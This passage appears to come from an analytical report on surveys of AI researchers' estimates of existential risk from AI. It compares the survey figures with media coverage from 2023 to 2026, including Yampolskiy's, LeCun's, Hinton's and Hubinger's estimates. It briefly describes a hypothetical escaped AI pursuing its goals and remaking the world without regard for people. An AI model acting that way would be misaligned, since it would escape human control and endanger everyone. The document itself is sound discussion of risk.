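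According to Portfolio, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three direct versions of the question in December 2024 gave 10 percent or more, so the median just reached 10 percent. For the three 2023 versions combined, weighted by number of answers, the share was 46.5 percent. A shift of four or five people in every hundred was therefore enough to double the median. Similarly, within the 2023 survey, the median was 10 percent for the version where 51 percent of people gave 10 percent or more, and 5 percent for the version where 47 percent did.

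The share of researchers giving 10 percent or more is a better measure of change than the median, and by that measure concern rose a little. Some of the rise could come from a difference in who replied, since the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent between the rounds. Concern has not risen steadily, either. On the question with five outcomes, the share giving at least 10 percent to the worst outcome fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023.

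### How many researchers stand at each end

Each extinction estimate is a single number, so counting the respondents at either extreme takes no elaborate modelling. The survey's forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones do need it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, with judgement calls at both steps.

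The best evidence on the highest estimates is a reanalysis of the 1,321 answers to the general question from 2023. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, mainly studied how 241 language models answer the same question, but he compared their answers with the human ones and found that the middle 90 percent of the human answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. About 5 percent of respondents therefore gave estimates above 70 percent. At most about 5 percent, and probably fewer, gave an estimate of near-certain doom, which starts at 90 percent. Because the range begins at 0, at least about 5 percent answered exactly 0.

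The December 2024 figures give a looser limit on the share who answered 90 percent or higher. Portfolio reports that 26 percent of the pooled respondents answered 25 percent or more, and that the mean was 18.2. Suppose everyone gave the lowest answer in their range. The 26 percent would contribute 0.26 × 25 = 6.5 points to the mean, the 25 percent who answered from 10 up to 25 would contribute 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and the rest would contribute 0. That totals 9 points, 9.2 short of the reported mean. Moving one respondent in a hundred from 25 to 90 adds 0.65 points, so at most 9.2 / 0.65, or about 14 percent, can have answered 90 or higher. The true share must be well below that, because 14 percent would require everybody else to have given the lowest answer in their range. Unless the share of very high answers changed a great deal in fourteen months, the 2023 ceiling of 5 percent is the better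 guide.

The key figure at the low end is the lower quartile of 1 percent that Hanania read off the December 2024 results. His median and upper quartile, 10 and 25 percent, fit Portfolio's shares exactly. Portfolio's figures don't confirm the lower quartile, but they don't conflict with it either. If it is right, at least a quarter of respondents gave an estimate of 1 percent or less. That is five times the upper limit on the share of 2023 respondents who thought doom was nearly certain.

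Not everyone in that quarter dismisses the subject. Some wrote 0, but many presumably wrote 1, and a researcher who sees a 1 percent chance that humanity loses everything could consistently support a large safety programme. LeCun's figure of below 0.01 percent is at least a hundred times smaller than 1 percent. Estimates near zero are common among researchers, but flat denial of any risk is rarer, and the 2023 answers suggest only that at least a twentieth of respondents go that far.

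A random sample of 20 respondents would therefore include about five near-zero estimates or a few more, at most one near-certain estimate, and a dozen or so in between. If 25 percent of respondents gave near-zero estimates and 5 percent gave near-certain ones, a random pair would include one of each about once in 40 tries. A producer who always books such a pair is choosing a combination that is unusual mainly because near-certain estimates are rare.

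### One wide spread, or two camps

The small share of researchers who gave very high answers doesn't settle whether opinion is bimodal, because one camp could be much smaller than the other. But if the 2023 respondents had split into one group near 0 and another near 95, about 17 percent of them would have had to be in the upper group to produce the mean of 16.2. Kauk's range allows at most 5 percent to have answered above 70. Even if all of them had answered 100, they would account for only 5 of the 16.2 points, and the other 11 must come from people who answered 70 or less. The mean is as high as it is largely because many researchers gave answers like 10, 20 or 50.

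The December 2024 responses show the same broad middle. Fifty-one percent of respondents gave an estimate of 10 percent or more, and only a few of them answered 90 percent or above. Estimates between 10 and 90 percent therefore came from nearly half of all respondents, and others answered 2, 3 or 5 percent. On a linear scale, the estimates form one wide spread that is densest near the bottom and has a long tail to the right. A finely divided chart would show several peaks, at 5, 10, 50 and so on, because people favor round numbers. The peak at 50 percent may include people who mean "I have no idea" as well as people who mean even odds.

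The answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024 were not spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. An even spread between 0.1 and 100 percent would put a third of the answers between 10 and 100 percent, but half of them were there. About a quarter or fewer were between 1 and 10 percent, and the rest, at least a quarter, were at 1 percent or below. Hanania's remark that answers were spread about evenly on such a scale referred to a 2022 chart of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100.

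A logarithmic scale has no place for zero, so the shape of the chart below 1 percent depends on how the person drawing it treats answers of 0. Kauk drew every answer of 0.1 percent or less, including zeros, along the bottom edge, which produces a modest pile there. Replacing each 0 with one in a quadrillion would instead produce a spike thirteen factors of ten below the answers of 1 percent, and the field would look split in two even though the respondents' opinions were the same. AI Impacts doubts that these small answers are precise anyway, and says many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. A second peak at the low end of a logarithmic chart is therefore weak evidence of a second camp of researchers.

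In 2023, 64 percent of respondents also gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely overall, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one, and among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. The median respondent put 10 percent on the best outcome and 5 percent on the worst, which suggests that the typical researcher puts most of the probability on the three outcomes in between. These answers supply much of the evidence that Weiss-Blatt's argument lacked for its claim that most researchers' views fall between paradise and apocalypse.

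Opinion about the pace of AI development was centred too. Asked in 2023 what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 80 percent of researchers chose the current speed or something somewhat slower or faster. Only 5 percent wanted "much slower" progress, and 16 percent wanted "much faster". By December 2024 the share wanting "much slower" progress had risen to 9 percent, and 34 percent wanted slower progress of any kind, the same share as wanted faster. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, although choosing whether to stop is a different question from choosing among five speeds.

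Field's two clusters remain the best argument that researchers fall into two camps. Estimates of extinction risk don't refute it, since Field didn't ask for any. A researcher can lean towards seeing AI as a tool and still put 5 percent on disaster, as nearly half of the AI Impacts optimists did. So even if there are two worldviews, researchers' estimates don't split into two matching groups.

### How the answer changes with the group

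AI Impacts surveys people who publish at conferences. Other surveyors have asked groups with different skills and interests, and the typical answer varies between groups by a factor of more than sixty.

| Group | When they answered | People | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | part of a group of 59 | extinction by 2100 | 3% |
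| General existential-risk experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 15 | extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2019 | 524 | "extremely bad" long-run result | 2% |
| AI Impacts, general question | 2023 | 1,321 | extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, three versions pooled | December 2024 | 1,489 | extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

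The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the 2022 tournament behind the first three rows. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests. Their median falls inside the near-zero band, so more than half of them would count as near-zero dismissers, and a sceptic on a talk show may well share the typical superforecaster's view. The contrast with AI researchers is weaker than it appears because the forecasters estimated literal extinction, which is narrower than the outcome in the AI Impacts survey, and did so before GPT-4 was released.

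The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, forecasters and members of the public, and scores their predictions as events unfold. In late spring 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article calls the panel the best available attempt at a forecast, and sums up the prospect of everyone dying as "probably not", with odds that remain worryingly high. The catastrophe in the panel's question doesn't match any row of the table, because it includes events far short of extinction and excludes a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies.

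The last row is the most useful for judging how many specialists think doom is nearly certain. The 59 respondents were surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such risks, and they are about as worried a group of specialists as a survey could find. Their mean estimate was 34 percent, but half put the risk at 25 percent or lower. By the same arithmetic as before, no more than a third can have answered 90 or higher, and the real share is likely much smaller, so Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent is far from typical even in this group.

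Some surveyors didn't ask for a probability. In a 2022 survey, 36 percent of computational linguistics researchers agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. This split doesn't show that the field has two camps, because a yes-or-no question divides any group in two, however smoothly its members' opinions vary. A 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors offered more than two answers about where "we will land with AI in the end". It found 20 percent extremely optimistic, 52 percent somewhat optimistic, 15 percent somewhat pessimistic and only 2 percent extremely pessimistic.

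The University College London team asked an open question that mentioned no risks, and Portfolio reports that 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. The rest of the AI Impacts questionnaire makes the two surveys look closer. In December 2024, 83 percent of its respondents thought that AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern in the next thirty years. For two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals, the figures were 46 and 43 percent. Both groups of researchers rank everyday harms first. AI Impacts also points out that the London team had a response rate of 4 percent and excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, so the 3 percent figure is no more reliable than AI Impacts' own.

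### Whether the wording produces the answers

Critics of AI Impacts think that asking researchers for the odds of extinction influences their answers. Most AI researchers don't routinely estimate those odds, and being asked may lead them to give a number above zero. Scientific American treats this framing as a source of bias separate from Dietterich's refusal to take part.

There is evidence that estimates of this kind depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format. Wording affects AI researchers' answers too. In 2023 their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every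 task better than people by 2047. For machines being able to do every occupation, which is very nearly the same event, the date was 2116.

The wording of the 2023 extinction questions may also have had a smaller effect on answers. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those asked about AI advances in general. Because answers cluster at round numbers, the medians exaggerate the gap, and the underlying difference of four points could be chance. But the loss-of-control version also had a median of 10 percent in 2022, which makes it more likely that naming a concrete cause makes extinction easier to believe in.

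AI Impacts has several replies. It asked the question in four ways, and the median was 5 or 10 percent each time. Half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5, let alone the 10 or 50 that many respondents entered. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen comparisons with other rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the others did. The million-fold effect has been found only once, among people without technical training in AI.

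The first of these replies is weaker than it looks, because all four wordings mention human extinction and ask for a percentage. Their agreement can't show how people would answer in a format without those features. The argument about 5 percent is much better, because it explains why a clumsy number format would distort the low end and leave the middle mostly alone. If the critics are right, a more neutral format would move some people from the middle into the near-zero band and hardly anyone into the near-certain band, so the near-zero group would outnumber the near-certain group by even more.

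AI Impacts acknowledges that its question's wording makes it unclear how much of each respondent's estimate is for literal extinction. It thinks the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other catastrophes. A reporter who compares the survey median with Hubinger's "over 10 percent" may therefore make the typical researcher sound more worried about extinction than they are.

### Who didn't answer

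The remaining doubt is about the 85 or 90 percent of researchers who never replied. In a comment on Grace's (2024) summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader argued that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who replied.

AI Impacts answers that the invitation never mentioned risk, so few people could have declined because of it. It also compared respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent called this a particular interest. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else, so activists on either side can't be producing that number. The 15 percent response rate is also ordinary for a survey of this size. Based on one review of online surveys,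 the expected rate is about 10 percent.

This argument is convincing for the median but much weaker for the shares at the two extremes. The near-certain group is at most about 5 percent of respondents, and people with a particular interest make up 10.3 percent, so everyone in the near-certain group could have a particular interest. AI Impacts itself thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. If, for illustration, people who put the risk at 90 percent or above were three times as likely to reply as other researchers, an observed share of 5 percent would correspond to a true share of about 1.7 percent.

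If people who put the risk at 1 percent or below were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the quarter of respondents who gave such answers would represent 40 percent of the field, and the median would drop below 10 percent. There is some reason to suspect an effect in this direction, if not of this size. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything. AI Impacts considers this a small loss and notes that extinction came up only on the third page, after many of them had probably left. But if all 492 had stayed and answered 0, they would have made up 15 percent of the enlarged sample. In 2024, AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. A dozen did, and two of them mentioned not wanting to encourage what such research leads to.

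A few gaps in the responses have the opposite effect or an unclear one. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher medians, so a complete sample would show somewhat more concern. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme results, both good and bad, so their low response rate slightly inflates the share of answers at both extremes. Nobody knows how the missing staff of the leading AI companies would have answered. Still, the most likely errors overstate the share of researchers who consider doom nearly certain and understate the share who put the risk near zero. For a comparison with news coverage, the first share is best treated as at most 5 percent and the second as at least 25 percent.

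## How prominent stories presented the estimates, 2023 to 2026

In the surveys, at most 5 percent of researchers were near-certain of doom, and at least 25 percent put the risk near zero. Prominent stories are hard to check against these results because some of the best-known voices at both ends of the range gave no figure, and headlines left out part of what the median meant. In one story a figure of about 10 percent was offered as reassurance, and in others it caused a panic. The episodes below were chosen because they were prominent or because a figure changed between the speaker and the headline, so they don't show how common such stories are.

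### Alarm and dismissal without percentages

On 29 March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's essay about an open letter that asked AI labs to pause for six months. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and called this "the obvious thing that would happen". He attributed the expectation to many researchers "steeped in these issues", himself included, but gave no percentage and cited no survey.

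Yudkowsky's prediction applies only if somebody builds such a system, a condition that is easy to miss. A reader who thinks there is a 95 percent chance that everyone dies if somebody builds one by 2050, but only a 20 percent chance that anybody does, would put the probability of extinction by that route at 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 percent. She agrees with Yudkowsky almost completely, yet her estimate is within the middle half of the December 2024 survey answers. As for the researchers steeped in the subject, the 59 AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026 gave a median of 25 percent. Their question didn't include the condition, so the two can't be compared directly, but 25 percent is lower than the word "obvious" suggests.

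Hundreds of people signed the extinction statement of May 2023, which gave no probability. It called only for making the risk a priority, so a person who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it as sincerely as a person who put it at 99 percent. Reporters got famous names and the word "extinction", but no information about how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

The best-known dismissal came a week later in an essay by Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm a16z. Andreessen (2023) put "Will AI kill us all?" first on his list of supposed risks, and near the top of the essay he ruled out "killer software and robots that will spring to life" and turn on people. *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (AIwire, 2023) quotes his main argument, that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error" because AI is not a living being that evolution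 has primed to fight for survival. He gave no percentage either, but calling something a category error amounts to calling it impossible, so his view counts as near-zero dismissal.

Andreessen's argument covers only futures in which a machine wants people dead. Soares described a different one in the CNN wire story that Scripps News carried three years later. An escaped AI might have no concern for people and some goal that more computers would help it reach. It would then remake the world, without malice, in a way that people couldn't survive. Andreessen would presumably reply that people own and control AI "like any other technology", but the two men disagree about whether people could keep control of a superhuman system. Readers can't learn about that disagreement from a percentage or a phrase like "category error".

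*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), published in Fortune on 15 June 2023, contrasted a poll of chief executives with the view of LeCun, who called an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Its headline covered business leaders' fears and one scientist's opinion. It left out the typical AI researcher's view, although AI Impacts had surveyed researchers the year before.

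The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, took up the disagreement on 22 June with the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, argued for it with the physicist Max Tegmark. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3 percent had changed their opinions by the end, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, credited the sceptics with a gain of 4 percent. A side can't gain more voters than changed their minds, so one of those figures is slightly off, perhaps through rounding.

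The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though more than 60 percent of the audience still disagreed with them. The news site The Hub led with the majority view, reporting that AI poses an existential threat "according to Munk Debates crowd". The vote is weak evidence of the audience's p(doom), because a person who puts extinction at 5 percent could reasonably vote for the motion (a 5 percent chance of extinction is a threat) or against it (humanity will very probably survive).

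TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives Bengio's estimate as 20 percent and LeCun's as below 0.01 percent. Bengio's figure is higher than most researchers' but falls within the middle half of their answers, so the article didn't pair the two extremes of expert opinion.

### How the 5 percent median became "wipe out humanity"

AI Impacts published the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024. Scientific American described the resulting headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI could "wipe out humanity".

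That wording leaves out the other part of the outcome, permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. Reporters had no separate figure for extinction from the general question, but they could have mentioned both possibilities, and some did. VentureBeat wrote that AI could cause "severe disempowerment" and even extinction.

VentureBeat used a different number from the same survey. Near the top, its story says that respondents saw "at least a 10% chance" of that outcome, but further down it says that only roughly half of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave more than 10 percent. "More than" is also slightly wrong, since the survey counted people who gave 10 percent or more, and people favour round numbers like 10. A reader who saw both VentureBeat and the 5 percent headlines could easily have thought that there were two surveys, or that researchers had doubled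 their estimate within a week.

The same VentureBeat story describes participants as "close to evenly split" on whether AI's effects will be good or bad. It reports that 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and that about 58 percent thought extremely bad outcomes a "nontrivial possibility". Many of the optimists also saw a real chance of disaster, so the percentages add up to more than 100, but "evenly split" implies two separate groups.

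The median appeared again in June 2024, in Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us*. Altchek wrote that a study of 2,700 researchers "indicated there's only a 5% chance" of AI leading to human extinction. She left out disempowerment, the other half of the outcome, and presented a median opinion as though the study had measured the risk itself. The question had 1,321 respondents, about half as many as she implies.

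| Where | The outcome as worded | The figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' question, 2023 | Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median of 5% |
| VentureBeat | "Severe disempowerment" and even extinction | "At least" 10% |
| Headlines of January 2024, as summed up by Scientific American | AI could "wipe out humanity" | 5% |
| Altchek, June 2024 | "Human extinction" | "Only" 5% |
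| Aaron Scher on TVW, November 2026 | AI "kills us all if we keep building it" | About 10%, the December 2024 median |

The words used to describe the number matter, as well as the outcome it refers to. Scientific American called the 5 percent estimate "sobering" but gave most of its article to people who thought the survey alarmist. Altchek called it "only" 5 percent because she was about to introduce someone whose estimate was 99.9 percent.

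The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* compares two groups, AI experts and superforecasters, instead of building the story on one person. The line under its headline reports that the superforecasters are more optimistic. The article opens with Enrico Fermi taking bets, before the first nuclear test in 1945, on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. It mentions that the physicist Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, so anyone writing about p(doom) ends up reporting opinions.

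### Where 99.9 percent came from

Altchek's story covered an interview that Roman Yampolskiy, who teaches at the University of Louisville, gave to the podcaster Lex Fridman. She wrote that Yampolskiy "pegs" the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9 percent.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman supplies the estimate in his introduction, placing Yampolskiy at "99.99 and many more nines percent". When Fridman then asked him for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilisation, Yampolskiy asked what period he meant, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy didn't give a number. He compared keeping a superintelligence safe for ever to building a perpetual motion machine, then restated the question as the chance of writing the most complex software in history at the first attempt, with no bugs for a century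 or more. About an hour later he said "99.9", but he was talking about how much confidence mathematical proofs could give that a system is safe. He said more resources would bring that confidence closer to 100 percent, but never all the way.

The attribution doesn't misrepresent his outlook. He told Fridman that if people create general superintelligence he sees no good outcome in the long term, and other stories give him even higher figures. The number of nines varies a great deal between them:

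| Source | Chance of doom | Chance of escaping it |
|---|---|---|
| Altchek | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fridman's introduction, and Scribner in 2026 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| TechRadar | 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million |

The most hopeful version, 99.9 percent, gives humanity 100,000 times the chance of survival that the least hopeful, 99.999999 percent, does. By comparison, going from the survey median of 5 percent to 99.9 percent cuts the chance of survival by a factor of 950. The difference between the versions would matter enormously to anyone calculating with them, but readers are unlikely to notice it because each version simply means "I'm sure".

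The headline also narrowed what Yampolskiy is sure of. He described futures in which everyone dies, futures in which everyone wishes they were dead, and futures in which people lose their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. People might also survive "like animals in a zoo". Fridman suggested to him that most of the undesirable futures involve no killing. Altchek's article lists the first three, but her headline mentions only AI wiping people out. The headline also omits the condition that general superintelligence is built. Yampolskiy advises against building it, and he would consider a world that followed this advice much safer. When Fridman asked what gave him hope, he answered, "I could be wrong. I've been wrong before."

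Altchek's story is otherwise one of the more balanced ones. Its text opens with Fridman's impression that most AI engineers he speaks with put the risk between 1 and 20 percent, and the next paragraph gives the survey median. Business Insider's editors put the 99.9 percent estimate in the headline and the low estimates of most researchers in the web address. Someone who only counted the quoted figures would find one extreme estimate among several moderate ones, and would miss that the extreme one appears in type several times larger.

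Fridman's reason for the interview is a fair defence of quoting outliers. He told listeners what the engineers he knew estimated, and said it was also important to talk to people whose estimates were 70, 80 or 90 percent. Anyone who heard the introduction knew that the guest's estimate was unusual, but people who saw only the headline would have to guess.

### One sceptic for a quarter of the field

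TechRadar's article lists estimates ranging from LeCun's, the lowest, to Yampolskiy's, the highest. LeCun considers doom less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. The writer adds, "Sadly, no one else is even close to being so optimistic."

In the 2023 survey, at least one in twenty of the 1,321 respondents who took the general question answered exactly zero. Those 66 or more people were all more optimistic than LeCun, but they are anonymous and he is famous. At least a quarter of the surveyed researchers were at the low end of the scale, yet LeCun was often the only person used to represent it. He was the sceptic in Fortune in June 2023 and in the Munk Debate a week later. In September 2026 Scribner quoted him at the low end of her list of estimates, and that November he gave the opposing view to Scher on TVW, where he said that "capture and centralized control" of AI is the biggest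 danger.

That could affect how readers judge the position. LeCun worked for Meta for most of this period, and readers who distrust a technology company's chief scientist could dismiss near-zero estimates along with him. Others who speak for the low end, such as Andreessen, aren't researchers and have money in the industry. Readers wouldn't learn from these stories that hundreds of people who publish at the main AI conferences also give low estimates.

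TechRadar and Scribner each gave the views of LeCun, Hinton, Musk, Yampolskiy and a fifth person (Bengio in TechRadar, Amodei in Scribner). In both lists, one of the five is near-certain of doom, at least four times the share among surveyed researchers. Another is near zero, a little below the survey's share. The other three, at 10 to 25 percent, are above the survey's median but within or at the edge of its middle half. It would be hard to do much better with five names, because including even one member of a group that makes up a twentieth of the field overrepresents that group. About three-quarters of random samples of five researchers would include nobody at 90 percent or above.

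### A book title and two kinds of reply

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, repeats the TIME essay's claim in its title, keeping the condition and giving no number. The claim is also hard to compare with an estimate of extinction risk, because someone who puts the risk at 5 percent may doubt either that anyone will build superhuman AI or that everyone would then die.

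Karanam opened her article the following month with the title and called its author the "guru of the AI apocalypse", a name she said some people used for him. She set his extreme view against the University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. But the survey had asked researchers what worried them most, so its results don't rebut a prediction about what would happen.

*Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives five experts' answers to the question in its title. It appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. A panel of five, unlike a pair, has room for somebody in the middle. But the question is the same as the Munk motion, and it invites a yes or a no from people whose real answer may be "probably not, but the chance is too high".

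A year after the book came out, Soares still said the most likely outcome was the death of "literally everyone on the planet." In the wire story on Scripps News, his critics Khlaaf, Xing and Lin objected to the lack of a mechanism. They gave no probabilities of their own, which is consistent with their view that the forecasts have no basis. As a result, the only estimates in the story come from people worried about extinction.

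### Hinton's guess at second hand

Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is the most often repeated estimate near the middle. It is at or above the December 2024 median and below the upper quartile of 25 percent. Hinton is also the most eminent person to give such an estimate, so he is the obvious choice for a reporter who wants a moderate figure from a named expert.

Stories report Hinton's estimate differently. TechRadar gives it as a 10 percent chance that AI wipes people out within 20 years. Axios gives it as a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction, with no time period. Scribner also leaves out the period, but she adds Hinton's view that such estimates are wild guesses. LeCun, who is on the opposite side from Hinton in most stories about AI risk, says the same thing a few lines earlier.

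Musk gave his estimate by agreeing with Geoff Hinton's, so a list that includes both can count one guess twice. At the Abundance Summit, Musk said he saw some chance that AI would end humanity, and added: "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton that it's about 10% or 20%". TechRadar quotes the sentence, but Altchek reports it as Musk's prediction of 10 to 20 percent, Axios says he put the risk "as high as 20%", and Scribner gives "around 20%". Between them, these last three versions drop Hinton's name, the "probably" and the lower figure. Someone who sees Musk and Hinton in the same list may assume that they reached similar answers independently.

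### "Over 10 percent", received as an extreme view

TechRadar's headline about Yampolskiy, who estimated the risk at 99.999999 percent, ends with "but don't worry, Elon Musk disagrees". The joke presents Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent as reassuring. In September 2026, an estimate of 10 percent, the bottom of Musk's range, caused a panic.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. The word "could" gives no probability, so a colleague who put the risk at 1 percent might have agreed with him. Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, then backed him and put the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. He also said Anthropic has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

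Many people took this for a terrible blunder, or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Axios pointed out that influential figures, including Hinton, Musk and Amodei, had been saying similar things for years, but it didn't cite the survey of researchers. The L.A. Times, whose headline asked whether there was "really a 10% chance" of AI killing everyone, and the CNN wire story didn't cite it either. The survey's 5 percent median had been public for more than two and a half years, and it would have been the most direct way to show readers whether Hubinger's view was unusual.

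His estimate alone does not make him extreme. The December 2024 median was 10 percent, and his estimate is far below near-certain doom.

But Hubinger's 10 percent was for extinction within ten years, a much stronger claim than the survey's extinction or disempowerment with no deadline. A researcher who gave the survey 10 percent might have been thinking of the next hundred years. If she thought the risk was the same in every decade, that would be about 1 percent per decade. If she also thought that half of the risk was extinction and half disempowerment, she would put extinction within ten years at about 0.5 percent, a twentieth of Hubinger's figure. These assumptions are only illustrative, and a researcher who expects the danger to arrive soon would be much closer to him. His estimate is probably well above the typical one, though nobody has measured by how much. So those who found it extreme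 had a point, because he meant extinction within a decade, but the public was reacting to the 10 percent.

The list of key points above the L.A. Times story attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", although only Hubinger gives it in the body. The list also shortens "within the next decade" to "this decade", possibly because Coxon, the other researcher in the story, said "by the end of the decade". It seems to have combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's probability, producing a claim that neither man made.

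Other stories that month included more alarmed views. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano was describing disempowerment, and the passage Axios quotes adds that "most people could die" if it happens. The headline over Chivers's report refers to extinction instead, the same substitution that the January 2024 headlines had made with the survey median.

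*Forsker deler sin vurdering af risikoen for AI-dommedag for menneskeheden* (Seetharaman and Holst, 2026) gave Danish readers even less information. Its headline reported that a researcher described the risk as "ridiculously high" but omitted the figure.

*AI kommer inte döda oss*, a column in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, offers more of a contrast. It lists views from that September, with Hubinger putting the risk at over 10 percent, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang promising it is zero, and Donald Trump calling the whole thing a bluff. Although Hubinger and Huang are on opposite sides of a loud argument, they might be only a little over ten points apart on the p(doom) scale. The estimates in the 2024 stories about Yampolskiy ran almost from 0 to 100.

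The columnist had also asked readers what worried them about AI. Just over 400 replied, most of them owners, directors or chief executives, and three mentioned the end of humanity. The poll was unscientific, as the columnist admits, and it measured worry among business people, not expert opinion. It does suggest that a month of extinction headlines hadn't displaced these readers' concerns about staff skills and the pace of change. The columnist blames the press, himself included, for giving managers an excuse to put off using AI, because someone who reads only headlines will conclude that it makes sense to hold off on a dangerous technology, and even more sense if it is a bluff.

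Dagens PS also reported a view in the lower-middle range. In *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, Fredrik Heintz, a computer science professor at Linköping University, says the threat to humanity is low but that nobody can rule it out. He is worried by how unpredictable some models are and wants outside observers to evaluate them. A large share of the surveyed researchers appear to hold a similar view. The headline includes "low" but omits his caveat that nobody can rule the threat out. Opinions like his are hard to make memorable, and because he gave no number, anyone compiling a list of p(doom) figures would leave him out.

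### Fifty Nordic experts and one web address

In November 2026 Svenska Dagbladet reported the answers of 50 Nordic researchers and experts to a question about "the downfall of humanity". The newspaper defined this as advanced AI causing, before 2050, human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This definition was unusually careful because it included a date and both outcomes, whereas the January 2024 headlines had given only one of the two.

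The summary by Omni, a Swedish news service, divides the answers into three groups. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg were the most pessimistic, putting the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak. A third group said far too little is known to make any estimate.

Omni's headline describes researchers as split, which is fair to those answers, though "split" suggests two camps and there were three. The web address mentions only the 80 percent answer, which is the top of a range given by three of the 50 people asked and may be the view of just one of them. Business Insider had done the reverse with Yampolskiy, mentioning the outlier in the headline and the field in the address. An address matters less than a headline, but it is often what people see when someone pastes a link into a message.

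Omni's summary gives a percentage only for the three professors. It also mentions people who called the risk low, without a percentage, and people who declined to estimate. Readers scanning for numbers will therefore see only the worried respondents and miss the rest, as they would miss the critics in the CNN wire story. Omni doesn't report a median or the size of the other groups, so readers can't tell whether the 50 were mostly sceptical with a few outliers or more evenly divided.

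If 60 to 80 percent was the most pessimistic answer, nobody in the group reached 90. That fits the AI Impacts evidence that few researchers consider doom nearly certain, but it is weak confirmation. Even if one expert in twenty held that view, a random group of 50 would include none of them about 8 percent of the time. Svenska Dagbladet's 2050 deadline would also lower the estimates of anyone who expects the catastrophe later.

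### The episodes side by side

| When | Episode | Who was quoted | Figure for the risk | Survey result or middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
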